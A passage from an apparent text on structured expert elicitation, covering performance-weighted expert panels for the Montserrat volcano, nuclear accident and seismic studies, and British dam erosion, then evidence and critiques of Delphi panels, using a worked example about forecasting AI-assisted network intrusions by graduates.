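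In one study where the seed questions were themselves the target questions, experts estimated each evening where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next day. Cooke and Goossens describe their performance as excellent, but the experts predicted the opening price no better than a historical average did. Comparing two ways of weighting experts cannot show whether the experts beat a simple formula, so an organiser with past data should also test one on the seed questions.

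## Performance weighting on volcanoes, nuclear plants and dams

Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat are among the few users of the classical model who have learned the answers to many of their target questions. They began using it soon after the Soufrière Hills volcano erupted in July 1995. Their forecasts looked only six months or a year ahead, so they could soon check them against what the volcano did. Nuclear and dam engineers have used the same method to assess accidents that may never happen.

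### Scoring the scientists on Montserrat

Two earlier crises made Caribbean volcanologists receptive to a formal method. In 1902 Mont Pelée killed about 29,000 people on Martinique. To avoid a repeat, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months in 1976, but the expected eruption never developed. According to Aspinall (2006), *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, the scientists had quarrelled in public, and their field lost credibility. In 1994 Willy Aspinall, a British consultant, and his colleague Gordon Woo proposed that in the next crisis volcanologists use the classical model, which Delft University of Technology had developed for the European Space Agency.

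The organisers hurriedly wrote a few seed questions during the first weeks. These tested how people reasoned about volcanic hazards more than how much they had read. One was about the percentage of deaths worldwide due to pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. Another was about the approximate cost of a well-known evacuation.

Over the next ten years, more than 70 scientists and technical staff answered these questions. Cooke and Goossens list 77 people and only five seed questions. Judging by their figures, the optimised version would have given all the weight to one of the 77. Her calibration score was 0.61, which on five questions means that one true value fell outside her ranges. The equal-weighted combination scored 0.39. Its ranges contained all five true values, but four of these were on the same side of its medians.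 This difference in scores does not justify giving one person all the weight.

Aspinall switched off the optimisation and scored people as if they had answered about a third as many questions, which brings the calibration scores closer together. For example, the score of someone with three misses in five could rise from 0.05 to 0.46, while the top scorer's would rise from 0.61 to 0.90, reducing the ratio between them from 12 to 2. Across the whole group, the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest fell from 48,000 to 27. The combined ranges became wider, which Aspinall regarded as a cautious picture of what the scientists did not know. He also found that people accepted these weights more readily.

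This compromise was sensible, but it means the usual evidence for performance weighting applies only loosely to Montserrat. The tests in the previous section mostly used optimised weights, which often give one or two experts all the influence. The Montserrat weights were probably closer to equal weighting, since the highest was 27 times the lowest and dozens of experts fell in between.

The scientists estimated the probabilities of events over the next six months and arranged them in an event tree. The first branches might be whether the eruption would stop or continue. Later ones covered whether the dome of fresh lava would collapse or explode, and whether the flows would stay in the Tar River valley or run north or west. Each probability had a 90% range, but the published tree usually left the ranges out because Aspinall thought they would confuse the public. Aspinall (2005) told nuclear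 engineers in *Performance-based expert judgement* that the group also used the method to set public alert levels quickly and keep a record of the reasons.

Some of the benefits had little to do with the weights, and equal weighting would have brought them too. People gave their estimates semi-confidentially, so they did not have to defend a view on a life-and-death question in front of colleagues, politicians or journalists. Local technicians also took part, and some of them knew the volcano's daily behaviour better than the visiting scientists did. Aspinall believes nobody would have taken much notice of them in a traditional hierarchy.

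### The deaths of June 1997

On 25 June 1997 part of the lava dome collapsed, and the resulting flows killed at least 19 people. All of them had entered the exclusion zone against official advice, according to Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*. (A later abstract, Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009), *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*, gives 21 deaths.)

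The scientists had warning of the collapse. The dome had grown out over one flank of the volcano, and four days earlier instruments had recorded an abrupt change in ground tilt and renewed earthquakes. Interviews with survivors showed that people had accepted a higher risk for some personal benefit. Such decisions are common in long eruptions. *Livelihoods, wellbeing and the risk to life during volcanic eruptions* reports that 63% of deaths directly due to eruptions occur after the first week. More than 44% of those later deaths, or over a quarter of the total, involve people who have gone back into a known danger zone. The study examined Montserrat and two other crises in detail and found that the need to protect a livelihood played a strong role in such decisions.

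More accurate probabilities would probably not have saved many of the people who died in June. They needed another way to earn a living, or somebody to stop them at the boundary. The form of the advice may have mattered a little more than its accuracy, because the scientists were then giving officials the probabilities of various eruptions, and nobody had yet worked out each resident's chance of being killed.

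Officials also found eruption probabilities hard to use. In August and September 1997, the scientists estimated the chances of an explosion reaching the north of the island, but decision makers were unsure whether the figures meant the north was "safe". The observatory gave clearer advice on Salem, a town closer to the volcano, calling it unsafe and recommending full evacuation. The authorities had already moved people out of the area in August, but a count in early November still found 134 people there.

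### From eruptions to expected deaths

Scientists met in Antigua in December 1997 to produce estimates that the governments of Montserrat and the United Kingdom could use. Baxter and his colleagues knew of no earlier risk assessment of this kind for a volcano in eruption. They took the probability of each event from the meeting, together with a range, and multiplied it by the probability that the event would affect a given area. The number of deaths in the area was then

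deaths = residents × share of residents affected × vulnerability

where vulnerability ran from 1, if people would have no effective protection, down to 0.5, if warnings or buildings might help. Since all these inputs were uncertain, a computer drew values from their ranges 10,000 times and counted how often each number of deaths occurred. The team did this for four ways of distributing the island's 4,089 remaining residents:

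| Where people live | 1 or more deaths in six months | 10 or more | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Nobody in the exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% | 0.2% |
| Nobody south of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Everyone in the northernmost area | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The first two rows differ only in where the 134 people in the Salem area lived. Moving this 3% of the population would have cut the chance of any deaths about 26-fold, but the chance of ten or more deaths only about fourfold, because smaller and larger disasters had different causes. The most likely deadly event was a moderate dome collapse, which had a probability of 1 in 10 and about five expected deaths, and threatened mainly the areas nearest the volcano. An explosion ten times as powerful as the largest in 1996 had a probability of only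 about 1 in 500, but its surges of hot gas could kill 100 people, some of them further north.

The team repeated the simulation ten times with different random numbers and concluded that the differences between the four layouts were real. This ruled out only random variation in the simulation, since an error in the scientists' probabilities would have affected every run. But even if the scientists had put the chance of a dome collapse at twice its true value, moving 134 people would still have cut the chance of deaths at least tenfold. A decision maker could therefore act on the advice without knowing whether the original risk was 5% or 13%.

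The assessment also gave each resident's yearly risk of death from the volcano, which ranged from 1 in 450 around Salem to 1 in 200,000 in the far north. Because the exact numbers were uncertain, the team presented them to the public using the broad bands of a scale used by England's Chief Medical Officer. Salem's risk was "moderate", which on that scale is only marginally tolerable to most people. The team regarded sending the results back to the scientists, so that they could revise their estimates, as a normal step in such an assessment, but had no time to do it.

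### How the later forecasts scored

The British government is responsible for the risks that the volcano poses to the islanders. It appointed a risk panel and, from 2003, a Scientific Advisory Committee, which usually met every six months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) describe in *Risk assessment case history* how the committee used the classical model to forecast 10 to 30 scenarios, typically for the following year. A forecast expired early if something significant happened at the volcano. The committee kept the same method from one meeting to the next so that a change in the estimated risk would reflect a change at the volcano rather than a new model.

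Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which comes from weather forecasting. If p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive skill score means that the panel's forecast was closer to the outcome than an "uninformed" baseline forecast. Of the 110 forecasts, 75 concerned threats to life, and the panel had positive skill on 83% of them.

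That result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives every event a 50% chance. If the panel gives 20% to a large explosion that does not happen, its Brier score is 0.04 against the baseline's 0.25, and its skill is 0.84. But someone who knew nothing about volcanoes and gave every scenario a 1% chance would also have positive skill whenever an event did not happen, and would match the panel's result if 83% of the scenarios did not happen. Against a baseline of 10%, which is more realistic for a rare event, the panel's 20% would have a skill of −3.

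A harder test would average the scores over all the forecasts and compare the average with that of a forecast based on how often such events usually happen. It could also compare the panel's weights with equal weights, which a test against an uninformed forecast cannot do. An outsider should run it, since Aspinall and Wadge were scoring a process they had helped to run. Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard up to 2014 had surprised the scientists or been larger than the scenarios they had considered. This is valuable evidence of a different kind, because a panel can't give a probability to an event nobody has thought of.

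It is also hard to tell how much the forecasts influenced decisions. The observatory, which monitors the volcano from day to day, recommends changes in the official hazard level, and the authorities decide on the zones without formally explaining their reasons to the committee. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few if any boundary changes can be traced to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with its advice. Nobody has set a tolerable level of volcanic risk for Montserrat, so the authorities have to judge what is tolerable each time.

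The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and 2014, when Aspinall and Wadge's account ends. They believe several flows that ran towards populated areas could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions. The restrictions are probably a large part of the reason nobody died, but it is impossible to separate the effect of the forecasts from that of daily monitoring and the memory of 1997.

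### Nuclear accident panels

NUREG-1150, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accident risks at five American power plants, drew on panels of experts and gave their members equal weight. Later in the decade, the Commission and the European Union ran joint panels on what would happen after radioactive material escaped from a plant. They kept much of the NUREG-1150 procedure and added parts of the classical model, including seed questions. Cooke and Goossens give the calibration scores of seven of these panels:

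| Subject | Experts | Seed questions | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Settling on dry surfaces | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Washing out in rain | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Transfer to animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

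The performance-weighted scores are inflated because they were computed on the same questions that set the weights. Three of the seven equal-weighted scores are below 0.05, a much larger share than across all 45 panels, so equal weighting did unusually badly on these nuclear subjects.

The panel on dry surfaces shows how this can happen. Its seed questions asked how fast particles had settled in past measurements, and 13 of the 14 true values were above the equal-weighted median. If the medians had been right and the questions independent, 13 or more values would fall above them about once in 1,100 times. Averaging cannot remove an error that most of the experts share. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, who avoided this error. But if the measurements had something in common that made particles settle unusually fast, this expert's good score across the 14 questions may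 reflect a single piece of luck.

Although the studies included seed questions, the sponsors balanced the panels and gave the members equal weight. Cooke and Goossens call this approach political consensus. The organiser includes equal numbers of experts from each interested group so that no group can complain of being outweighed. That is reasonable when two sets of regulators have to accept the same figures, but answers to the seed questions showed that the approach could also produce badly calibrated estimates.

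No weighting improved the estimates of movement through soil. All four experts did badly on the seed questions, and rechecking the questions and answers did not explain why. Cooke and Goossens attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck. The seed questions were still useful, because without them the four experts' estimates would have looked as trustworthy as any others.

These panels also needed ranges for the transfer coefficients in computer models of how radioactivity moves through soil, plants and animals. These coefficients set how much passes from one stage to the next. Even the institutes that had built the models could not supply anyone able to give ranges for them. Analysts instead asked experts for ranges for quantities that the models predict, then worked backwards to the coefficients. This is a laborious way to follow the rule that questions should concern something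 observable, but it let the experts answer questions about quantities they knew.

### The case against scoring seismic experts

For earthquakes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance relies on discussion among experts rather than scoring them on seed questions. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published recommendations on using experts to estimate how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear site. The aim was to represent the range of views across the informed technical community, and later versions use the wording "centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations". Experts discuss the competing models at length and are supposed to evaluate all of them instead of defending their own.

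Cooke and Goossens quote a passage from the guidance about a panel of five experts with one outlier. If only about one specialist in a hundred shares the outlier's view, equal weighting still gives that view 20% of the influence. The guidance therefore suggests that a weight of 1/100 might be proper.

The choice can matter enormously. Suppose that four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The combined estimate is

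- about 1 in 4,800 with equal weights,
- about 1 in 50,000 if the fifth expert has a weight of 1/100, and
- 1 in 1,000 if the fifth expert does best on the seed questions and gets all the weight.

There are good reasons not to score the experts here. The earthquakes that matter most to a nuclear plant may come thousands of years apart, so seed questions have to be about smaller ones and may not be a relevant test. Seismologists also disagree about which model of the earth to believe, and ten questions are unlikely to settle that disagreement. A regulator who relied on one expert because of ten answers would have trouble defending the result to other seismologists.

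But a view's popularity is poor evidence that it is right, as the panel on dry surfaces found. Cooke and Goossens call the SSHAC approach a census because it measures what experts think but not how well they judge. They prefer what they call rational consensus, in which all parties agree on a method before they know the result, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke a scientific principle. One of their principles is that the experts' numbers must be tested against data. In 2005, Aspinall similarly argued to the nuclear engineers that testing was the way to deal with "Expert 5", whose influence was a known problem in seismic hazard studies.

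The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Cooke and Goossens accept that when nobody can find relevant seed questions, rational consensus is impossible and the analyst should use a census or a political consensus instead. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether shaking in moderate earthquakes is relevant to shaking in great ones. It is probably relevant to some parts of the problem, such as how shaking fades with distance, but much less relevant to how often the largest earthquakes occur. An organiser could test experts on the first and take a census on the second.

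### Internal erosion in British dams

Britain has about 2,500 ageing dams, many of them earth embankments. Water seeping through an embankment can carry soil away until the leak grows out of control, a process engineers call internal erosion. To model how quickly this happens, Alan Brown, an engineer at Kellogg Brown & Root, and Aspinall used the classical model in a 2004 study to get figures that were missing from the records. Eleven reservoir engineers answered 74 questions, including 11 seed questions. The target questions covered quantities such as the smallest leak an inspector would notice, the flow at which failure becomes inevitable, and the time between the two.

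Many of the engineers gave ranges that were far too narrow. The engineer with the best overall score had a calibration score of only 0.01, but the equal-weighted combination scored 0.49. The engineers must have been wrong in different directions, so the average of their distributions covered most of the true values. Performance weighting roughly doubled the information score and raised the calibration score to 0.62, which is hardly a difference on 11 questions. Combining the engineers' distributions, even with equal weights, therefore provided most of the protection against overconfidence.

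The study's owners did not want the method to give most of the panel zero weight. For the main results, they and the analysts kept all 11 engineers and limited the highest weight to 100 times the lowest. They then tried a second version in which at least six engineers, a majority, had to keep some weight. On one question, going from 11 engineers to six moved the combined median from 987 to 1,470 and the 90% range from 17.5–22,000 to 51–25,000. The shift in the median hardly matters when the ranges are that wide. Most of the other results also changed little, because the five engineers who dropped out had had little influence.

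Aspinall also removed the six remaining engineers one at a time. No single engineer dominated the result, though three had a noticeable effect. One of the three had given particularly narrow ranges on the seed questions, which raised his weight. Removing him improved the combination's calibration more than removing anyone else did, including the engineer with the lowest weight, but it also made the combined answers much less precise. The study's owners chose the six-engineer version for the erosion model.

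The engineers split into two schools of thought on how long the slowest 10% of cases take to fail, which a single combined figure would have hidden. This split may be more useful than the weighted average for deciding how often to inspect a dam, because the two schools could imply different inspection intervals. Someone could then look at past incidents to find out which school is closer to the truth. Aspinall compared the panel's ranges with experience data and theoretical leakage models, which gave some check on the answers.

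### Time, cost and feedback

The three applications differ most in how often the experts had to face the results:

| | Montserrat | Joint nuclear panels | British dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the estimates | British and Montserrat governments | European Union and U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Kellogg Brown & Root and the environment department, DEFRA |
| What the estimates informed | Alert levels, exclusion zones | Models of accident consequences | A model of internal erosion |
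| Who made the decision | Civil authorities | The sponsors | The study's owners |
| How often experts gave estimates | About every six months | Once per panel | Once |
| What tested the estimates | Seed questions and 110 outcomes | Seed questions | Seed questions, experience data and leakage models |

Only the Montserrat panel could learn from its own forecasts, but its organisers kept scoring newcomers on the original seed questions. They could have drawn better questions from the eruption, such as the volume of the dome in three months' time, and measured the answers. Such questions would have made the weights more relevant and, after a few years, provided enough answers to compare performance weighting properly with equal weighting.

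The effort a study takes depends mainly on the number of questions and experts. Aspinall estimates one person-month to one person-year for a whole study, and between a few hours and a week of each expert's time. Cooke and Goossens recommend interviews of no more than half a day, because experts tire after about two hours. The panel on early health effects had 489 questions. Answering them would take each expert nearly five working weeks at the 20 or so a day that some practitioners suggest, though experts can answer related questions faster.

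Nobody has that long during an eruption, but Aspinall reports that an organiser can compress the work. The Montserrat committee kept its list short, partly because its members found the process burdensome. A facilitator who understood the method was even scarcer than time, since many volcanologists had never expressed their views as probabilities and some were reluctant to start during a crisis.

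## Delphi panels and what revising estimates achieves

The scientists who assessed the risk on Montserrat in December 1997 had no time to look at the combined results and revise their estimates. That revision is the core of a Delphi panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four defining features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback controlled by a facilitator, and a statistical group answer, which is the mean or median of the last round whether or not the experts agree.

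Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the U.S. Air Force. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes the problems they saw in committees. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, and studies had found no significant link between that influence and competence. Much of the discussion is irrelevant to the problem, and members feel pressure to compromise. In Delphi, anonymity reduces the dominant talker's influence, controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant discussion, and combining the answers statistically lets the panel finish without agreeing.

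### Two rounds with five estimates

Suppose five experts answer the earlier question about how many of 100 graduates will break into a test network with the model's help. The facilitator reports a median of 25, and everyone moves halfway towards it:

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 15 |
| Expert B | 15 | 20 |
| Expert C | 25 | 25 |
| Expert D | 35 | 30 |
| Expert E | 65 | 45 |
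| Median | 25 | 25 |
| Highest minus lowest | 60 | 30 |

The company then runs the trial, and 60 graduates succeed. The median was 35 too low in both rounds, but the spread halved, so anyone who saw only the second round would think the panel knew more than it did. The second-round estimates also no longer covered the true figure, as the first-round estimates had. The mean moved further from the true figure, falling from 29 to 27, because E started furthest from the median and so moved the most.

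All five behaved reasonably, given that they learned only the others' estimates. Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the median cannot change unless somebody crosses it. An expert who is simply drawn towards the median has no reason to cross it. To do so, she needs a new fact or argument, or second thoughts of her own.

### The first RAND study

RAND first tried the Delphi method on a question whose answer nobody could check. Dalkey and Helmer published an account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), after the original report had been secret for ten years. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical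 vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further rounds they ranged from 167 to 360. The highest estimate went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Results like this made Delphi popular, but they are not evidence that the experts moved closer to the truth. Dalkey concedes that when no one can check the answer, all anyone can say is that opinions converge.

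The exercise produced a useful outline of a model as well as the number. The experts supplied this outline in explaining their answers, and others later worked it out in detail. Dalkey thought Delphi was one of the most efficient ways he knew to uncover the implicit models behind people's opinions.

### Experiments with known answers

In 1968 RAND ran a series of experiments in which students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, the students usually saw the median of their group's answers and the quartiles, the two values that mark off the middle half.

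Across eleven groups, Dalkey found that the median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. No group had more losses than gains, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. However, it was small, and much smaller than the convergence. How far a student moved depended mainly on how far their first answer was from the median, and much less on how far it was from the truth.

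Agreement is weaker evidence that people are right when they reach it after seeing the median than when they reach it independently. In the first round, the medians were usually closer to the truth on questions where the answers were close together. The second-round answers were closer together, but their medians were further from the truth than a first-round spread of that size would have suggested. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

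It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. In an earlier RAND experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions and revised their answers after feedback, while 11 others revised theirs without it. The second group's answers were just as accurate and, on all but two questions, converged about as much. In the 1968 experiments, however, two groups that rethought their answers without feedback improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16, while a group with feedback improved on 8 and got worse on 5. Dalkey took this as a clear sign that feedback helped. But a split of 8 to 5 could easily be due to chance, and when one of the two groups without feedback later received it, that group improved on six questions and got worse on six.

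Studies outside RAND were even less favourable. Rowe and Wright cite two in which feedback added nothing, or even did harm, compared with simply asking people to estimate again. An organiser who can't run a full Delphi should at least ask everyone to estimate twice.

In one variation, 30 students gave three quartiles for each question instead of a single figure. Their second-round median was better than their first on ten questions and worse on one, the best result of the series. There was no control group, but the result is a reason to collect ranges in a Delphi panel too.

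### Who moves, and when that helps

A Delphi panel's average estimate can improve even if nobody learns anything new, provided that the less accurate experts revise their estimates more than the others. Dalkey called panellists who kept their first estimates "holdouts" and those who changed them "swingers", and the holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright likewise found that the more accurate panellists changed their estimates less, so the average shifted towards them.

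The arithmetic is simple. If an expert starts at x and moves a share k of the way to the panel's mean, then

change in the mean = −cov(k, x)

where the covariance is positive if people with high estimates move by larger shares, and negative if people with low estimates do. If everyone moves by the same share, the mean stays exactly where it was.

In our example the first mean was 29. Suppose D and E have watched beginners use the model, so they keep their estimates of 35 and 65 while the others move halfway to the mean. The mean rises to 33.2, which is closer to the true figure of 60. If instead A, B and C keep their estimates and D and E move halfway, the mean falls to 24.8. The spread shrinks from 60 to 48 in the first case and to 42 in the second, so the facilitator can't tell from the convergence whether the mean has become more or less accurate.

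This kind of improvement is limited, because a mean that shifts only because the swingers move towards it cannot pass the average of the holdouts. Dalkey's students did somewhat better than this limit allows. The whole group beat its holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and 125 in the second, so some useful information must have come into play between rounds, though Dalkey could not explain how.

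The mechanism fails if panellists keep their estimates because they are confident rather than because they are right. A 1975 study found that confident panellists revised their estimates less, but Rowe and Wright found no such relationship. Confident experts are no more accurate on average, so a few who are sure but mistaken could pull the panel's estimate further from the right answer. The organiser can use seed questions to check whether the experts who keep their estimates are also the ones who scored well.

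It also fails when the experts share an error or know too little. The nuclear panel on dry surfaces shared an error that moving towards the middle would not have removed. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow, staff from a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others. A panel that starts very close to the truth also has little to gain, and Dalkey's groups tended to move away from the first-round median when it was nearly right.

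### Comparisons with averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, is the usual summary of the evidence. Delphi beat a plain average of independent or first-round estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is weaker than the score of 12 to 2 suggests. If the two methods were equally good, a score of at least 12 to 2 would come up about 0.6% of the time, but only five of the 12 studies reported significant gains, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi was ahead more often than not, ahead by an amount that could be chance, or ahead only under some conditions. Parenté and colleagues, for example, found that panels improved at predicting when an event would happen but not whether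 it would. Many of the comparisons were also between the last round and the first, so Delphi gets credit for any improvement people would have made just by thinking again.

Delphi's 5-to-1 record against meetings would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A forecasting study by Robert Campbell adds evidence from real economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of 16 indices, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face and agree on an answer. Discussion made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases and improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already used most of what they knew, so discussion could only add pressure to agree.

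Results vary partly because researchers have tested very different procedures under the name Delphi. Most used students and almanac questions, and gave participants only averages as feedback. Rowe and Wright think results from such simplified versions probably understate how well the method works, since students who know nothing about a subject have no good reason to stick to their answers or to persuade anyone. They also acknowledge that ordinary meetings may do better in practice than in experiments, because real committee members care about the result and know something about one another's strengths. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured group methods.

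### Sackman's critique

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from within RAND. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 studies and recommended that companies and governments drop the conventional method until somebody had validated it. He found vague questions, loosely chosen experts, hasty answers to complicated problems and few links to facts that could prove a forecast wrong. In many cases, experts' opinions were indistinguishable from laymen's. His book *Delphi Critique* (1975) repeats the most damaging charge, that the panels' agreement was "manipulated group suggestion" rather than real consensus.

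Helmer called Sackman's critique a singularly vituperative attack that rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to the responses. Other writers partly agreed with Sackman about the early studies but blamed the people who had run them, arguing that Delphi looked so simple that people without the necessary skills used it.

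Sackman was right to distrust convergence. RAND's own experiments had already shown that people moved their estimates more toward the group median than toward the true answer, and a facilitator who keeps reporting the median until the holdouts give in will get agreement on almost anything. Many of his other complaints are about bad questions and badly chosen panels, which would spoil any method of structured expert judgment, including performance weighting.

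His remedy is harder to defend. He measured Delphi against professional standards for opinion surveys and experiments, which ask, among other things, whether the respondents are a proper sample of a defined population. That matters if the aim is to find out what engineers in general believe, but an organiser who wants the best estimate of how a dam will fail would rather have eight engineers chosen for their expertise than eight chosen at random. Delphi should be compared with what the decision maker would otherwise do, such as call a meeting or average a few guesses, and Sackman expressly left out any systematic comparison with competing techniques. He also described his conclusion, that most Delphi results are probably unreliable, as suggested but not proven.

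The demand for validation was fair, and researchers have only partly met it. When Rowe and Wright's review appeared 25 years later, the editorial *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* noted that validation studies were still few and often failed to describe the relevant conditions.

### Feeding back numbers or reasons

An expert who sees only the panel's median learns that others disagree with her but not why. She can respond only to being in a minority, which is the group pressure that Delphi is supposed to remove. Anonymity spares her embarrassment in front of colleagues, but she still knows that most of them disagree with her.

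In the second round of Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, some people saw the group's averages, some saw other people's reasons without the averages, and some estimated again without any feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their estimates least but improved the most, because their changes tended to be towards the truth. The other two groups made bigger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to it. An earlier study by Best also found that reasons and averages together could work better than averages alone.

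Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons. In one of his experiments, students whose answers fell outside the middle half had to explain their answers, and everyone in the group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. The group did no better than one that saw only numbers. This may be because a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little to explain. A penetration tester who has watched the model work through a break-in has much more to explain, so the later result is probably the better guide for a panel of specialists, though it also needs to be replicated.

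The classical procedure asks only the experts at the extremes to justify their estimates, which is one-sided in the same way as Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey. The easiest way for experts to avoid this extra work is to move toward the middle. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting anonymous reasons from everyone. Two experts who both answer 25 may have different reasons, and one of them may be making a mistake that a colleague can correct.

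In our example, E might cite the tests mentioned earlier, in which the model usually got past the step where beginners get stuck. Anyone who didn't know about the tests now has reason to estimate well above the median of 25. If the tests used an easier network, someone else can point that out before the next round.

### Discussion between private estimates

Exchanging written reasons is slow, and people misread them. Conversation is quicker but again lets a dominant talker sway the group. In 1967 Dalkey tried to combine the advantages of both in an experiment with ten graduate students at RAND, in two groups of five. For half of the 20 questions, a group discussed the problem under strict rules. A leader chosen by lot wrote the relevant facts on a blackboard, the students worked out an answer in several ways, and then they agreed on one. For the other half they used questionnaires. The questionnaire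 answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the agreed answers on 7, a difference that by itself could be chance. Dalkey was more struck that the median of quick first guesses would have been more accurate than the consensus after a fairly thorough discussion.

Those groups had to agree, but the nominal group technique doesn't require agreement. People make private estimates, discuss them and then make private estimates again. Rowe and Wright list six studies that compared this technique with Delphi. Two favoured nominal groups, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. The two methods are similarly accurate, and Delphi is cheaper because the experts need not be in the same place at the same time.

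The IDEA protocol uses the same sequence. Each expert investigates the questions and gives a private estimate with reasons, usually in the four-step format. The facilitator shows the panel everyone's estimates without names, and the experts openly discuss where they differ, what evidence they have and whether they have read the question the same way. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates. Because they are private, a junior member who might not dare to contradict a professor in the discussion can still give her own number.

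The six workshops in Australia and New Zealand described earlier followed this order, and the groups mostly did well compared with their best-regarded members. This doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because participants also had a second chance to think.

One of the RAND experiments in Dalkey's 1969 report comes closer to separating the two. Twenty-three people estimated 20 quantities, revised their answers after seeing the median and quartiles, then talked in groups of two or three and estimated privately once more. The median changed as follows:

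| | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After numerical feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Over both steps | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion moved the median on more questions than numerical feedback had, but almost as often away from the truth as towards it. These were again almanac questions, on which most people had little evidence to share. Experts who all rely on the same report also have little to gain from discussing it. The case for IDEA's discussion round is stronger when specialists know different things or when a question can be read in more than one way.

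### Rounds, stopping and disagreement

Two or three rounds are usually enough. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which the quality of estimates rose until the fourth round, and another in which accuracy rose until the third and then fell. Dalkey's questionnaire groups in 1967 were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, perhaps because they had tired by then. Experts also drop out as the rounds go on, and nobody knows whether those who leave are the worst estimators or the busiest people.

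A Delphi panel usually stops when the answers are stable. Stable answers may still be far apart, and Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus among people who have good reasons to disagree. The organiser should set the stopping rule before the first round so that they aren't tempted to stop as soon as the median suits them. For the hacking question, the panel could stop after three rounds, or after two if the median has moved by less than 5 and nobody has offered a new reason.

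The published result should include the first round as well as the last, because the first-round spread is the better guide to how far off the panel may be, especially when combined with the experts' ratings of their own competence. Dalkey could not identify the more accurate students from their individual self-ratings, but a group's average self-rating on a question did help predict the group's error. When groups rated themselves highly, their median answer was typically off by about 15% if their first answers were close together, and by a factor of 2.6 or more if those answers were widely scattered. These figures come from students answering almanac questions, so a panel of specialists would need its own, which it could get from its seed questions.

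A single figure can badly misrepresent a divided panel. Suppose the final estimates are 10, 12, 15, 60 and 65. The median is 15, but if the expert who said 10 had dropped out before the last round, it would have been 37.5 without anyone changing their mind. Quartiles of 12 and 60 show that the panel is unsure, but not that nobody on it expects a figure near 30. It is more informative to report that three experts expect 10 to 15 successes and two expect 60 to 65, with each side's reasons. The organiser can then look for evidence that would distinguish between the two views. A trial with ten graduates might be enough, since one side expects about one of them to succeed and the other about six.

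## Scoring separate dimensions before the overall call

The members of a Delphi panel can correct one another's mistakes about a number. Dimension scoring suits judgments that aren't estimates of a single number, such as whether a recruit will make a good soldier or whether a company is worth buying. Many decisions depend on such judgments, and dimension scoring is meant to reduce the halo effect in them.

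### Interviews for the Israeli army

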